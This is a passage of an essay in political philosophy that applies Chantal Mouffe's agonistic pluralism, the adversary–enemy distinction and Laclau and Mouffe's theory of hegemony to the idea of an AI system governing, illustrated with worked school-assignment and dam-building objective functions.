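# Agonistic pluralism and the adversary–enemy distinction as objections to government by AI

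## Three models of democracy and what government by AI would mean

Agonistic pluralism is a theory of democracy that the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe set out in the 1990s and 2000s. According to the theory, citizens will always be in conflict over basic values, so every political agreement leaves somebody out, and democracy depends on giving that conflict a place in its institutions. Mouffe wrote about parties, voters and citizenship. Others have extended her argument to artificial intelligence (AI), starting by asking what people would lose by letting an AI system govern if it could find the policy that best serves everyone.

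The question assumes that the system works, setting aside the usual worries about automated government, such as biased data and faulty software. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, which is mainly about online platforms, Lazar (2024) argues that algorithms may properly govern people if they serve justified ends, follow legitimate procedures and stay in the hands of those with the authority to use them. A system that always found the best policy would meet the first condition. How much the other two matter depends on what one thinks democracy is for. Mouffe (2000) compares three accounts of its purpose in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*: the aggregative, the deliberative and her own.

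### One school dispute, three models

New York City uses a computer system to assign pupils to schools. The Spanish philosopher Innerarity (2025), in *Governance of Algorithms*, describes the debate over whether the system should satisfy as many individual preferences as possible or give the schools a balanced social mix. There are good reasons for both, and people also disagree about how much of one to give up for the other.

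The aggregative model takes people's preferences as given and adds them up. The economist Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, argued that mass democracy had made the classical idea of popular sovereignty inadequate, and defined democracy as a system in which people accept or reject their leaders in competitive elections. Anthony Downs developed the idea in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957). According to Mouffe, theorists of this school gave up on the "common good", assumed that people act from self-interest, expected order to come from bargains between interests, and thought it better to discourage wide participation. Under this model, one parent in New York might prefer the nearest school and another a mixed classroom, and neither would have to justify that preference to the other. Parties would offer different admission rules, voters would choose between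 the parties, and the winners would strike a bargain, perhaps allocating some places by lottery. On this view, people would lose rather little under an AI system that measured preferences more finely than an election does, apart from their power to dismiss whoever governs.

Deliberative democrats such as the American philosopher John Rawls and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas look for an agreement that people accept because they find it justified, not just a bargain. Rawls uses a thought experiment, the "original position", in which people choose principles of justice while leaving their own interests and circumstances out of account. Habermas describes an ideal discussion in which everyone has an equal chance to speak, to question the agenda and to challenge the rules of the discussion itself. He treats it as a standard to approach but does not expect anyone to reach it. Under either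 scheme, the parent who wants the nearby school has to find a reason that a family across the city could accept, and "it suits my child" is not such a reason. Habermas allows that some conflicts between interest groups over who gets what can end only in compromise, so part of the school dispute might end that way too. An AI system that calculated the right admission rule would skip the parents' own reasoning, which, especially for Habermas, would give the rule its authority. Rawls perhaps leaves more room for such a system, because he ties legitimacy to a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse, and a calculated policy might fit within one.

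Mouffe thinks both models make politics too much a matter of reason and neglect passions and collective identities. (She summarizes Schumpeter, Downs, Rawls and Habermas as an opponent, and her summaries should be read with that in mind.) Her agonistic model is named after the Greek word for a contest. She asks democrats to agree on the principles of liberty and equality but expects them to keep disagreeing about what those principles mean, a combination she calls a "conflictual consensus". The New York case is not hers, but it fits. One camp can read liberty and equality as the freedom of every family to choose, the other as an equal start for the children of rich and poor. More discussion may bring a compromise, which Mouffe would count among the "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". Whatever rule the city adopts, one camp will have lost, and the winners must keep treating it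 as an adversary with a right to fight back, not as an enemy. On this model, people governed by an AI would lose the open fight and the knowledge that the rule in force is one side's victory. Mouffe would also reject the question's premise, because she denies that a consensus without exclusion can exist, and a policy that best serves everyone looks very much like one.

### The AI administrator and its objective function

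Lazar defines AI as the methods by which a computer system represents its surroundings and acts on them to achieve an intended outcome. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (Panagopoulou, 2025) paraphrases the European Union's AI Act as listing both recommendations and decisions among the outputs of such systems. Democratic theory needs to distinguish the two. An AI administrator is an AI system that chooses public policies or decisions, rather than only advising on them, by pursuing a stated objective.

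The usual way to state an objective to a machine is an objective function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. The system then searches for the outcome with the highest score. Suppose that *P* is the share of New York families who get their first choice of school, and *M* is a measure of how socially mixed the schools are, with both running from 0 to 1. A simple objective function would be

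*S* = *wP* + (1 − *w*)*M*

where *w*, also between 0 and 1, is the weight on family choice. Take two invented plans. Plan A gives 80% of families their first choice and scores 0.4 for mix; plan B gives 60% their first choice and scores 0.7 for mix. If *w* is 0.5, plan B wins by 0.65 to 0.60. If *w* is 0.7, plan A wins by 0.68 to 0.63. The order turns over at exactly 0.6.

A computer can compare a vast number of plans in this way once somebody has supplied *w* and the formula for *M*. The formula might count income, race, home language or earlier test scores, and each version would favour different plans. Innerarity's point about New York is that these choices are value judgements. He writes that algorithms are built to reach objectives that people have set in advance and contribute little to setting them. He accepts optimisation itself but objects to what he calls the ideology of optimisation,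 the belief that carrying out an objective efficiently makes it unnecessary to discuss the objective.

### Four grades of AI government

"Government by AI" can mean anything from an AI that writes briefing notes to one that holds sovereign power, and an objection that defeats one arrangement may hardly matter to another. The four grades below differ in what the system decides and what it leaves to people.

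| Grade | What the system does | In the school dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Analyses options and recommends one; people decide | Forecasts what each plan would do to choice and mix |
| Case decider | Decides single cases under rules that people wrote | Places each pupil under the city's admission rules |
| Policy maker | Chooses the rules, in order to serve an objective that people set | Redraws catchment areas and admission rules to maximise *S*, using the city's value of *w* |
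| Objective setter | Chooses the objective | Picks *w*, or replaces choice and mix with some other aim |

The agonistic objection is weakest against an AI that advises rather than administers, because ministers and voters can ignore its advice and go on arguing. The objection gains some force if ministers routinely approve the system's recommendations or debate only the plans it gives them. It is also weak against an AI that decides individual cases, so long as the rules leave little room for judgement, because the political fight is still over the rules, as it was before. The objection is stronger when the rules are vague. If a family may transfer on grounds of "hardship" and the system decides what counts as hardship, it is choosing between rival ideas of fairness each time it decides a case.

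The objection becomes strong with the policy maker, even though people have set the objective. Innerarity accepts a role for optimisation if citizens decide what to aim at and keep the power to reopen that decision, including the choice of means. Mouffe's theory suggests a stricter view. If democratic principles exist only through conflicting interpretations, as Mouffe holds, then a city that has voted for "social mix" has not yet settled what it voted for, and every new catchment map reopens the dispute. She adds that closing a debate always excludes some possibilities, and that those who close it should not escape responsibility by pointing to a general rule. An official who defends a map by saying that it maximises *S* does just that. How much this matters in practice depends on how easily the losing side can get *S* changed. A yearly vote on *w* and *M* would answer much of the objection,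 while an objective that the founders fixed for a century would answer none of it.

The agonistic objection applies in full to an AI that sets society's aims, however good those aims are. Mouffe describes a democratic society as one in which no limited social actor can claim to represent the whole, and such an AI would be in the position of representing the whole.

### How far governments have gone by late 2026

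AI advice is already an ordinary part of government. According to *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026), nearly all governments in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, have adopted AI in some form. The working group sees a shift from tools that answer questions to "agentic" systems, which plan and carry out their own steps towards a goal and within limits set by a person. It also thinks the technology is developing faster than the measures to keep it safe.

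Computers also decide cases, as in the New York school system. Panagopoulou writes that automated systems now play a significant role in government decisions. Innerarity writes that they make a significant portion of those decisions, but he gives no figure. Some of these systems are not AI in the strict sense. School-matching systems, for example, come from algorithmic mechanism design, which Lazar lists among the methods that are not AI. The distinction makes little difference to the agonistic objection, which concerns who settles the aims and would apply to systems of either kind.

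Governments have announced far more use of AI than they have put into practice, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has made some of the largest announcements. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, set a target of moving half of the government's sectors, services and processes to agentic AI within two years, and described AI as an executive partner in government. Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap* that by late November the Cabinet had approved a strategy for this and the government had named 17 companies and other partners. The strategy also aims to halve the time officials need to develop strategies, which would bring AI close to policymaking.

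The UAE has so far authorised something more modest. In September its Cabinet approved the launch and use of an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants. Al Amir writes in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that they are to assess policies and laws, make recommendations and follow up on ministers' decisions. In *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, Al Amir describes a federal decree-law that lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions but forbids AI systems to exercise those bodies' discretionary powers. Officials must oversee the systems and tell people when AI played a substantive part in preparing a decision with legal consequences for them, and people keep their existing rights to object and appeal. On paper, the law therefore allows an adviser, and something like a case decider where a decision leaves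 no discretion, but it does not allow an AI system to take over a ministry's judgement about policy. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties, so an AI system there would mostly take over powers that voters never held, and the UAE's experience will be a poor guide to what a democracy would lose.

Albania has gone furthest symbolically, with an AI "minister" called Diella. But the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government account of a new public purchasing system, describes Diella as still in preparation for the work and decisions as remaining with humans. Neither country has announced an AI system that would choose the aims of policy.

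### Four positions and five disputed questions

There are four competing positions on whether to go further. Those who argue from Mouffe hold that an AI administrator would shut out conflict that democracy needs, and that this conflict would return in a more hostile form. Optimisers reply that a system pursuing a well-chosen objective could do more for people than their quarrelling politicians do. Deliberative democrats want citizens to reach decisions by reasoning together, and some would use AI as a mediator. Designers of contestable systems accept automated government provided the people affected can challenge a decision, the rule behind it or its purpose, and get it changed.

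They part over five questions:

- Can better reasoning, or a better way of adding up preferences, settle a disagreement about ends, such as the right value of *w*?
- Does conflict that finds no outlet in government come back as enmity?
- Can a system that maximises welfare answer people's need to belong to a side?
- Would political antagonism end if there were plenty of everything?
- Should there be one administrator for the whole world, or several rival powers?

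## Mouffe's argument from the enemy to the adversary

Mouffe developed her idea of the adversary by arguing with Carl Schmitt, a German jurist whose politics she rejects. Schmitt looked for a distinction that would mark off politics as good and evil mark off morality, or profitable and unprofitable mark off economics. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he settled on friend and enemy. He had published a first version in 1927, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt*, and he joined the Nazi Party in 1933.

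Schmitt means a public enemy, a group that another group may have to fight, rather than someone a private person hates. The enemy group need not be wicked, and trading with it may even be profitable. It is an enemy because its way of life is alien enough that conflict with it could, in the extreme case, end in killing. Schmitt adds that no rule fixed in advance and no neutral third party can decide such a conflict, because only those involved can judge whether the other side threatens their way of life. He gives politics no subject matter of its own. A quarrel about religion or wages becomes political once it is intense enough to divide people into friends and enemies.

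Schmitt concluded from this that only the state may decide who the enemy is, including enemies among its own citizens, because it has to keep the peace at home. If the parties within it become one another's enemies, the result is civil war. He therefore attacked the pluralists G. D. H. Cole and Harold Laski, who treated the state as one association among many, alongside churches and trade unions. He thought the world could hold many states, but that no state could survive if rival groups within it each chose their own enemies.

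Mouffe told Pablo Ouziel, in the published interview *Agonistic Representative Democracy in Europe*, that she and her co-author Ernesto Laclau had not read Schmitt when they wrote *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (1985), and that a Greek friend later pointed out how similar their view of conflict was to his. She thinks that what they called antagonism is the same as Schmitt's distinction between friend and enemy. She keeps his claim that nothing can eradicate such conflict and his complaint that liberals discuss politics in terms borrowed from economics or morality, but she rejects his conclusion that pluralist democracy is impossible.

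According to Mouffe, Schmitt and Habermas both assume that antagonism and pluralist democracy are incompatible. Schmitt accepts antagonism, so he gives up pluralist democracy and ends up defending an authoritarian state, while Habermas wants to keep democracy and so has to deny antagonism. Mouffe argues that antagonism can take more than one form. If opponents can learn to fight as adversaries, a state can contain deep conflict without civil war.

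Mouffe distinguishes "the political" from "politics". The political is the possibility of antagonism, or conflict between enemies, that is present in all human relations. Politics is the set of practices and institutions that create order while that possibility remains. For example, school boards and ballot papers are part of politics, while the chance that parents on two sides of a catchment boundary will come to see each other as a threat is part of the political. Hannah Arendt, by contrast, thought of the political as a space of freedom and common action, and Mouffe puts Rawls and Habermas in the same tradition. Mouffe places herself with Thucydides, Machiavelli, Hobbes, Weber and Schmitt, who start from division.

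### The argument in five claims

Mouffe (2010), in *Política agonística en un mundo multipolar*, an essay in Spanish and English, gives the reasoning in a compact form. It comes down to five claims:

1. An identity exists only through its difference from something else.
2. Political identities are collective, so every "us" marks off a "them".
3. Any relation between an "us" and a "them" can become one between friend and enemy.
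4. So no society can remove the possibility of antagonism.
5. A consensus without exclusion would be an "us" without a "them", so it is impossible.

The fifth claim follows from the second and does not depend on the third or fourth. Somebody could therefore accept that every consensus leaves people out and still doubt that leaving them out risks enmity.

The first claim is based on the work of the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure and the philosopher Jacques Derrida. Saussure held that the word "mother" has a meaning only because related words such as "father" and "daughter" exist. Henry Staten, drawing on Derrida, proposed the term "constitutive outside" for what a group or order must exclude to have an identity. Mouffe adds that such differences often come with a ranking, as between man and woman or black and white. The claim is hard to deny as a point about meaning, but it implies very little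 about conflict. "Tuesday", for example, gets its meaning from the other days of the week, but the days are not in conflict.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh thinks the argument fails at the second claim. *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?* (Abizadeh 2005) begins with two arguments, one from Hegel and one from Charles Taylor, that a person becomes a self only through recognition by other people or dialogue with them. Abizadeh argues that extending this to groups is a compositional fallacy, the mistake of assuming that whatever is true of the parts is true of the whole. The people who recognise and talk to me may belong to my own group. Mouffe relies on Derrida instead, and Abizadeh says she confuses difference with the presence of an "other". A group must define itself against something, but that need not be other people. Many Europeans after 1945, for example, defined their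 common institutions against the continent's own history of war.

This objection defeats the second claim if that claim is meant to hold for all identity, but it does less damage to a narrower claim about government. When a city adopts one admission rule, it rejects the others, and the families who wanted those have lost, whether or not their loss gives anyone an identity. Mouffe makes much the same point in the interview with Ouziel when she says that there is always a path not taken. The idea belongs to her theory of hegemony, the process by which one contingent arrangement of power comes to seem natural. To show that a policy excludes somebody, then, she needs only a lasting disagreement among the people who live under it. But without a theory of identity to guarantee that the disagreement will last, she can claim only that a policy that excludes nobody is unlikely on any question people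 care about, not that it is impossible.

### From an outside to an enemy

Mouffe's third claim is that an "us" and a "them" can become enemies, but need not. They become enemies when people who had seemed merely different begin to look like a threat to our identity and existence. Any division, whether religious, ethnic or economic, can then become the site of an antagonism.

How much this establishes depends on what "can" means. In a weak sense, it means only that nothing in the idea of a group rules out its having enemies one day, which is as true of chess clubs as of nations. In a stronger sense, it means there is a real risk that every society has to guard against. The stronger claim needs evidence about when people start to feel threatened, and the argument from identity provides none. Many groups have no enemies even though every group has outsiders, so the existence of outsiders cannot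 by itself explain enmity.

Mouffe's third claim is that any relation between an "us" and a "them" can be antagonistic. This also does not entail that there must always be antagonism somewhere. Any house in a city can catch fire, which is a good reason to keep a fire service, but it does not prove that some house is always burning. Mouffe's wording is inconsistent about whether antagonism is always possible or always present. In 2000 Mouffe described the conditions of human coexistence as "always potentially conflictual", but the 2010 essay omits the word "potentially".

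She also uses "antagonism" in two senses. One is a struggle between enemies. The other is a conflict that has no rational solution, which Mouffe says in *Agonistic Democracy and Populism* is exactly what the word means. Either can occur without the other. Two sisters may stay on good terms even though they never agree about whether to sell their parents' house and no argument could settle it. Two villages may be enemies because of a rumour that a single fact would refute. The claims about "us" and "them" concern enmity, but whether reason can settle political conflicts depends on whether people's values are irreducibly plural.

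Mouffe's best evidence that the risk is real is historical. After the Cold War, Francis Fukuyama presented liberal democracy as the only model left, and then Yugoslavia broke up. Mouffe recalls that liberal theorists blamed remnants of communism or something peculiar to the Balkans, because their theories left no room for antagonism. The case shows that people who have shared a state can become enemies, though not that every division is equally dangerous, and the local explanations she dismisses may be partly right. Still, the fourth claim amounts to little more than a precaution, and harm this severe justifies one even if it is rare. Governments should not build institutions that work only if serious hostility never returns.

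Mouffe sometimes claims only that her view is useful in this way. She told Ouziel that she would never call it the truth about politics but would defend it pragmatically, as a starting point from which people can understand more political events. Taken that way, her view is a hypothesis to be judged against others. That is hard to reconcile with her earlier statement, based on a different argument, that a free and unconstrained deliberation of all is a "conceptual impossibility".

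### Wittgenstein and the limits of procedure

Mouffe takes that argument from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and aims it mainly at Habermas's ideal discussion. She does not mention groups or enemies in it.

Wittgenstein held that people who share a definition will still fail to communicate unless they also largely agree in their judgements about how to apply it. Two officials applying the rule that lets pupils transfer on grounds of "hardship" may both define hardship as serious difficulty in reaching the assigned school, yet disagree about whether a ninety-minute bus ride counts. If they then defined "serious", they could disagree about how to apply that definition too. At some point people apply a rule in the same way because they have learned the same practice, which Wittgenstein calls agreement in a form of life. On his account, rules are abridgements of practices,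 rather than something people first invent from principles and then apply to cases.

Mouffe infers that no procedure is purely neutral, because every procedure involves ethical commitments. She argues that the particular ways of life Habermas treats as obstacles to an ideal discussion make discussion possible. She borrows Wittgenstein's image of slippery ice, where the absence of friction makes conditions ideal but walking impossible.

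The point about procedures is persuasive. Even to apply a rule as simple as "everyone may speak", the chair of a meeting relies on a sense of what counts as an interruption. Mouffe's inference from this to the impossibility of consensus is weaker, because it depends on how widely people share a form of life. At one point she writes of "our human form of life". If that is the relevant one, everyone shares it, and universal agreement remains possible in principle. If forms of life are local, so that secular and devout parents live in different ones, a rational consensus between them looks hopeless, but so does the common allegiance to liberty and equality that Mouffe asks of them. She needs their ways of life to overlap enough for the shared allegiance but too little for rational consensus. Many democracies may well be in that condition, but the impossibility of consensus would then be a fact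 about those societies and would not follow from the nature of language.

### Enemy, adversary and competitor

The New York dispute over school places can illustrate all three of Mouffe's categories. Suppose an organisation campaigns to bar the children of recent immigrants from the best schools and to deny their parents any say in the rules. It treats those families as enemies, because it sees them as having no legitimate place in the dispute and wants to exclude them permanently. The supporters of family choice and of social mix are adversaries, as long as each camp accepts that the other may campaign, win and reverse the policy. Two candidates for an education post who both accept the existing rule, and differ only over who would run the department more efficiently, are competitors, because either can win without changing who has power over whom.

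Mouffe distinguishes the adversary from the competitor because she thinks liberals confuse the two when they imagine politics as neutral ground on which elites take turns in office. Schmitt had similarly complained that liberalism turned the enemy into a business competitor or a partner in debate, and his complaint also raises a problem for Mouffe. He would call her adversaries enemies if they might one day kill each other, and debaters if they never would.

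Her answer is that an adversary is still an enemy, but a legitimate one. Both sides accept democratic procedures, which "tame" or "sublimate" the antagonism without removing it. Mouffe says that this remaining antagonism separates her from other agonists such as William Connolly and Bonnie Honig. She thinks their approach allows that politics could one day coincide completely with ethics. But her metaphors describe a result and very little of how to reach it. Jones (2014), in *Chantal Mouffe's Agonistic Project*, objects that she never properly explains what would persuade enemies to treat each other as adversaries. He sees a paradox in this, because the deeply divided societies that have the most to gain from her model may also find it the hardest to adopt.

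Mouffe says more about the opposite change, from adversary to enemy, which happens when people define their opponents in moral terms. In her example, opponents of right-wing populism in Europe labelled a wide range of parties "extreme right", from neo-Nazis to the newer populists, and drew a cordon sanitaire around them. According to Mouffe, this replaced the frontier between left and right with one between good and evil, which made agonistic debate impossible. Schmitt had noticed something similar about wars fought in the name of humanity, in which one side denies that the other is fully human. Mouffe wanted democrats to fight the populists politically instead. Her own theory limits that advice, however, since some parties may really reject the principles that adversaries have to share.

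### What adversaries share, and who stays outside

Adversaries share what Mouffe calls a conflictual consensus on liberty and equality for all. In the interview with Ouziel, she says they can still disagree about what liberty is, what equality is, and who belongs to "all". Liberal conservatives, social democrats, neoliberals and radical democrats give different answers, and each has its own idea of citizenship. Jones compares adversaries to chess players who have opposed styles but accept the same rules. The comparison suits procedures such as elections, but it suits the principles less well, because adversaries argue about what equality means while chess players agree on what counts as checkmate.

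Changing sides is therefore a large step. Mouffe calls it more a conversion than a process of rational persuasion, and compares it with Thomas Kuhn's account of how scientists come to accept a new paradigm, the framework within which they choose problems and judge solutions. When a mother leaves the camp for family choice and joins the camp for social mix, she may correct a forecast, but she also gains new allies and comes to see a reserved place at a popular school as something owed to another child rather than taken from her own. Wittgenstein thought that where two irreconcilable principles meet, people can give each other reasons only up to a point, and after that comes persuasion. This is plausible for people whose politics is a large part of who they are, but a parent with a mild preference may switch after reading about exam results, and "conversion" seems too grand a word for that.

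Mouffe keeps the word "enemy" for those who reject the conflictual consensus and therefore cannot take part in agonism, the conflict between adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their position. Jones reports that in a 2011 lecture at the University of Kent she suggested excluding enemies, but he could not tell whether she meant that their views should have no place in politics or that they should lose rights as citizens. Taking away their rights would come close to Schmitt's idea of a state declaring an enemy at home. Jones himself would leave groups such as the Amish alone unless so many people withdrew that stability suffered. He also cites the political theorist Monique Deveaux on an ethnic group whose sole aim is to secede. This case fits Mouffe's categories badly because the group's members might believe in liberty and equality and still refuse to settle anything within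 the existing state.

It is also unclear who decides where the border between adversary and enemy runs. If the principles exist only in rival interpretations, each camp can accuse the other of having abandoned them. Supporters of religious schools that teach boys and girls separately may call the practice an exercise of liberty, while critics may call it a rejection of equality. Mouffe offers no neutral test for settling such disputes, and her theory implies that there could not be one.

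Critics argue that Mouffe reintroduces rational consensus under another name. Knops (2012) accuses her of a performative contradiction, which means making a claim in a way that the claim itself rules out. She claims that rational consensus is universally impossible, but she defends this with rational arguments and assumes agreement on ethical and political principles. Jones considers a similar charge and replies on her behalf that the agreement she needs is much thinner than the one Rawls or Habermas seeks, because it fixes no particular content for liberty or equality. Thinness doesn't answer the charge by itself, because a principle needs some content to exclude anyone, and anyone it excludes can reasonably ask for a justification.

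Mouffe's own reply is better. She never held that democracy could do without limits. In 2000 she wrote that democracies have to restrict which kinds of confrontation count as legitimate in public, and that they should acknowledge these restrictions as political instead of presenting them as requirements of morality or reason. Her consensus therefore differs from the kind she calls impossible, because it leaves people out and its supporters admit this. Knops's point about her use of arguments is not decisive either, because people can give reasons for a view without believing that reasons would persuade everyone. His point about her universal claim is stronger. She can avoid it by keeping to the pragmatic defence she gave Ouziel, but then she has to stop saying that consensus is impossible in principle.

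Admitting that the limits of pluralism are political choices may change little at first for the people they exclude. A movement that wants to abolish elections faces the same ban whether officials call it unreasonable or an enemy. Over time, though, people who know that somebody chose a limit can ask for a different one, which they have little cause to do if they think reason requires it. Defenders of male suffrage often presented the exclusion of women as natural, and campaigners had to show that it was a decision that voters and parliaments could reverse. The drawback of Mouffe's position is that she has no proof to offer a committed opponent of democracy. She accepts this because she thinks people become democrats through practices and institutions they identify with, and seldom through argument.

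### Can an AI administrator be an adversary?

Mouffe was writing about people, and applying her categories to an AI administrator goes beyond anything she argues in these texts. The policy maker from the school dispute is a good test case. It redraws New York's catchment areas to maximise *S*, with the weight *w* on family choice set at 0.5, and the department that runs it tells parents that it takes no side.

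The department is wrong in one respect, because a weight of 0.5 favours the socially mixed plan B over plan A, so the system does serve one camp's position. But it lacks most of the features of an adversary in Mouffe's sense. Adversaries belong to an "us", want their reading of liberty and equality to prevail, accept their opponents' right to fight, and can be beaten. The system has no fellow members and does not stand for election.

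The people behind the system are better candidates for the adversary. In a 1929 lecture, Schmitt described how Europeans had moved from theology to metaphysics, then to morality and then to economics, each time hoping for neutral ground and finding a new fight there. By his day they had placed their hopes in technology, because it serves everyone. He argued that technology is not neutral for that very reason, since any side can use it as a weapon and no political decision follows from it. He was thinking of radio and film, but the point also applies to AI. The families who want more choice oppose the coalition that persuaded the city to set *w* at 0.5, and the system is that coalition's instrument. If the coalition openly admits this and can lose the next vote on *w*, the two camps remain adversaries.

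A problem arises when officials deny that there is anything to dispute. Schmitt thought that calling oneself scientific or neutral and one's opponent political was an especially intense way of engaging in politics. An official who accuses protesting parents of "politicising" an optimal map does this. Schmitt's remark is too broad if it covers every claim to impartiality, because it would then apply to any judge or statistician. But an official who applies a rule that the losers can change is in a different position from one who tells them that the rule is beyond dispute.

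The argument from Wittgenstein suggests that partiality can also be less visible. A system that learns to decide hardship transfers from past rulings will tend to reproduce the judgements of the officials who made them. The ninety-minute bus ride will count as hardship if they usually counted it. Those rulings may favour one camp even if the written definition of hardship favours neither, and parents who read only the definition would never find out.

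An objective setter, which picks *w* for itself, has no coalition behind it that voters could defeat. Its opponents could obey it or try to get rid of it, and getting rid of an opponent is how people deal with an enemy. It would also combine a norm fixed in advance with a third party that has no stake in the outcome, and Schmitt thought neither could ever settle an extreme conflict. This hardly matters for school places, since people accept lotteries and arbitrators for many other decisions, but it would matter a great deal to a community that believed its survival was in question.

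An AI administrator fits most easily into the category of competitor. If a city chooses between a human official and a machine only by which achieves the higher *S*, the two are competing for a job whose purpose neither contests. Mouffe accuses liberals of seeing politics this way, and choosing on that basis would make their view accurate in that city.

The system need not represent everyone who objects as mistaken. Suppose a father prefers plan A. If he wrongly believes that plan B would double his daughter's journey, a correct forecast answers his objection. If he simply wants his first choice of school, the system has already counted him in *P*, as one family among many. But if he thinks *w* ought to be 0.7, he has made no error that the system could detect, and the calculation has no place for his objection, because *S* scores plans and not values of *w*.

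A better design could give it one. Programmers could have the system report the winning plan for every value of *w*, including the switch at 0.6, or have it treat *w* as uncertain and take objections as evidence about the right value. The father's opinion would still be only information for somebody else's decision. An adversary has a right to fight for victory, beyond being consulted. Refining the model cannot confer that right, but a law can if it lets the father's camp campaign for 0.7 and binds the system to the result.

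Even where the system classifies objectors as mistaken, they are not quite enemies. People usually want to teach opponents they think are mistaken, not eradicate them as they would opponents they think are evil. An AI administrator could patiently explain its maps to citizens, who would be more like pupils than enemies. Adversaries also think each other wrong. A social democrat can believe that neoliberals have misunderstood equality and still accept that they may win and govern. So the father stops being an adversary only if the finding that he is mistaken is enough to settle the dispute.

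## The objective function seen through Laclau and Mouffe's theory of hegemony

An AI administrator can judge a citizen mistaken only by the standard of its objective, so the weight of that judgment depends on where the objective came from. In *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* (second edition 2001), Laclau and Mouffe explain how a standard that one side has won through politics can come to look as if nobody chose it. They were writing about Marxism and the left, so applying their theory to an objective function extends it beyond the book.

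### One dam, three objectives

Suppose an AI administrator has to decide whether to dam a river. City dwellers make up 60% of the population and would each gain 10 points of welfare from cheap electricity. Farmers make up 30% and would each gain 2 points from irrigation. The other 10% live beside the river and would each lose 40 points, because the reservoir would cover their homes and burial grounds. The system multiplies each figure by the group's share of the population and adds up the results.

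The table shows the outcome under three objectives. One counts everybody equally, another counts the river community's loss twice, and the last values that loss at the market price of the community's land and fish, only 5 points per person.

| Objective | City dwellers | Farmers | River community | Total per head | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +6.0 | +0.6 | −4.0 | +2.6 | Build |
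| Double weight on the river community's loss | +6.0 | +0.6 | −8.0 | −1.4 | Do not build |
| Loss at market price | +6.0 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +6.1 | Build |

In every row, the system correctly finds the best decision for the objective it has. But it cannot choose between the three objectives, just as the New York system could not choose its own *w*.

There are arguments for all three objectives. Equal weights treat every person alike. A defender of the double weight might say that taking away what people have is worse than failing to give them something new, and a critic could reply that the 40 points already include that. Market prices come from real transactions rather than interviews, but the land may be cheap because its owners are poor. Giving the system all three objectives with a probability for each would not avoid the choice, since someone would have to set the probabilities. The population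 could vote, though no method of combining rankings meets every reasonable condition, and 60% of these voters live in the city.

Other choices matter as much as the weights. If the river community lived across a border and the government counted only its own residents, the average would rise to +7.3. The time horizon can also reverse the decision. Suppose the original figures cover fifty years, after which silt fills the reservoir and the gains stop, while the community keeps losing at the same rate. Over a hundred years its loss doubles, and with equal weights the total is −1.4 again. If the government then counts each year's effects 3% less than the previous year's, harm in the second half-century weighs about a fifth as much as harm in the first, and the decision again favors the dam. An engineer could make either change without changing the weights, and most citizens would never hear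 of it.

Some objections may not fit on the scale at all. Suppose the river is sacred to the people who live beside it, and one of them refuses to answer when an interviewer asks how much compensation would make up for its loss. With equal weights, the dam's gains and losses balance when each member of the community loses 66 points. Any finite figure she gave would likewise imply that a large enough gain in the city could justify the flooding, which she denies. Recording her loss as infinite would give one believer a veto over every public work, and leaving the entry blank would leave her objection out. The designers could instead forbid the system to flood sacred sites. That would respect her view better than any number, but somebody would still have to decide which sites are sacred.

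How analysts treat neutral answers can change a result even when nothing sacred is at stake. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) reports on a workshop in Montréal where residents compared images of public spaces from two versions of an image generator, one of them adjusted to local preferences. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The share favouring the adjusted version is 70% if an analyst drops the neutral answers, but only a third if the analyst keeps them. Mushkani thinks a city should treat so much neutrality as a matter for government to look into, rather than force it into an optimisation. Some of those residents may have liked both images equally, which is very different from refusing to put a price on something like a river.

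### From articulation to sedimentation

Laclau and Mouffe took up the word "hegemony" from earlier Marxism. Antonio Gramsci, an Italian Marxist who wrote in Mussolini's prisons, used it for the leadership that a class gains when it stops pursuing only its own narrow interests and presents its aims as those of society. He assumed that one of the main economic classes would always lead. Laclau and Mouffe drop that assumption and argue that no group is destined to lead. They also argue that interests do not exist ready-made in the economy, because politics helps to create the interests that politicians claim to represent.

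This is already a problem for the dam calculation, which starts from three groups with known gains and losses. A fisherman's daughter who works in the city belongs to two of them. Her brother may never have thought of himself as a member of a "river community" until somebody organised a campaign against the dam.

Laclau and Mouffe begin with **articulation**, their term for any practice that changes what things are by relating them to each other. An official who enters a burial ground and a kilowatt-hour in the same column articulates them. The burial ground becomes a cost that electricity can offset. Laclau and Mouffe call the resulting structure a discourse, and they count physical objects and institutions as part of it, as well as words.

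Critics often take this to mean that nothing exists outside language. Laclau and Mouffe answer with the example of an earthquake, which happens whatever anybody thinks, but whether people regard it as a natural event or as the anger of God depends on a discourse. Likewise, the valley will be under water whether officials record a loss of 5, a loss of 40 or a desecration.

Meanings could keep shifting indefinitely, so people need **nodal points**, privileged terms that hold the meanings of other terms in place. Laclau and Mouffe stress that the hold is only partial, because no single discourse can contain everything there is to say about a thing. In the dam case, the welfare point is the nodal point. Once officials accept it, "fair compensation" comes to mean enough points to cancel a loss, "waste" means points forgone, and a "reasonable" opponent is one who disputes the number of points.

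A **chain of equivalence** links demands that have little in common except an opponent. In *On Populist Reason*, Laclau (2005) imagines migrants who settle in shantytowns outside a growing city and ask the local authorities for housing. The matter ends there if they get it, but if they do not, they begin to notice that their neighbours have asked without success for water, health care and schools. The separate requests become linked claims, and a division forms between the people and the authorities.

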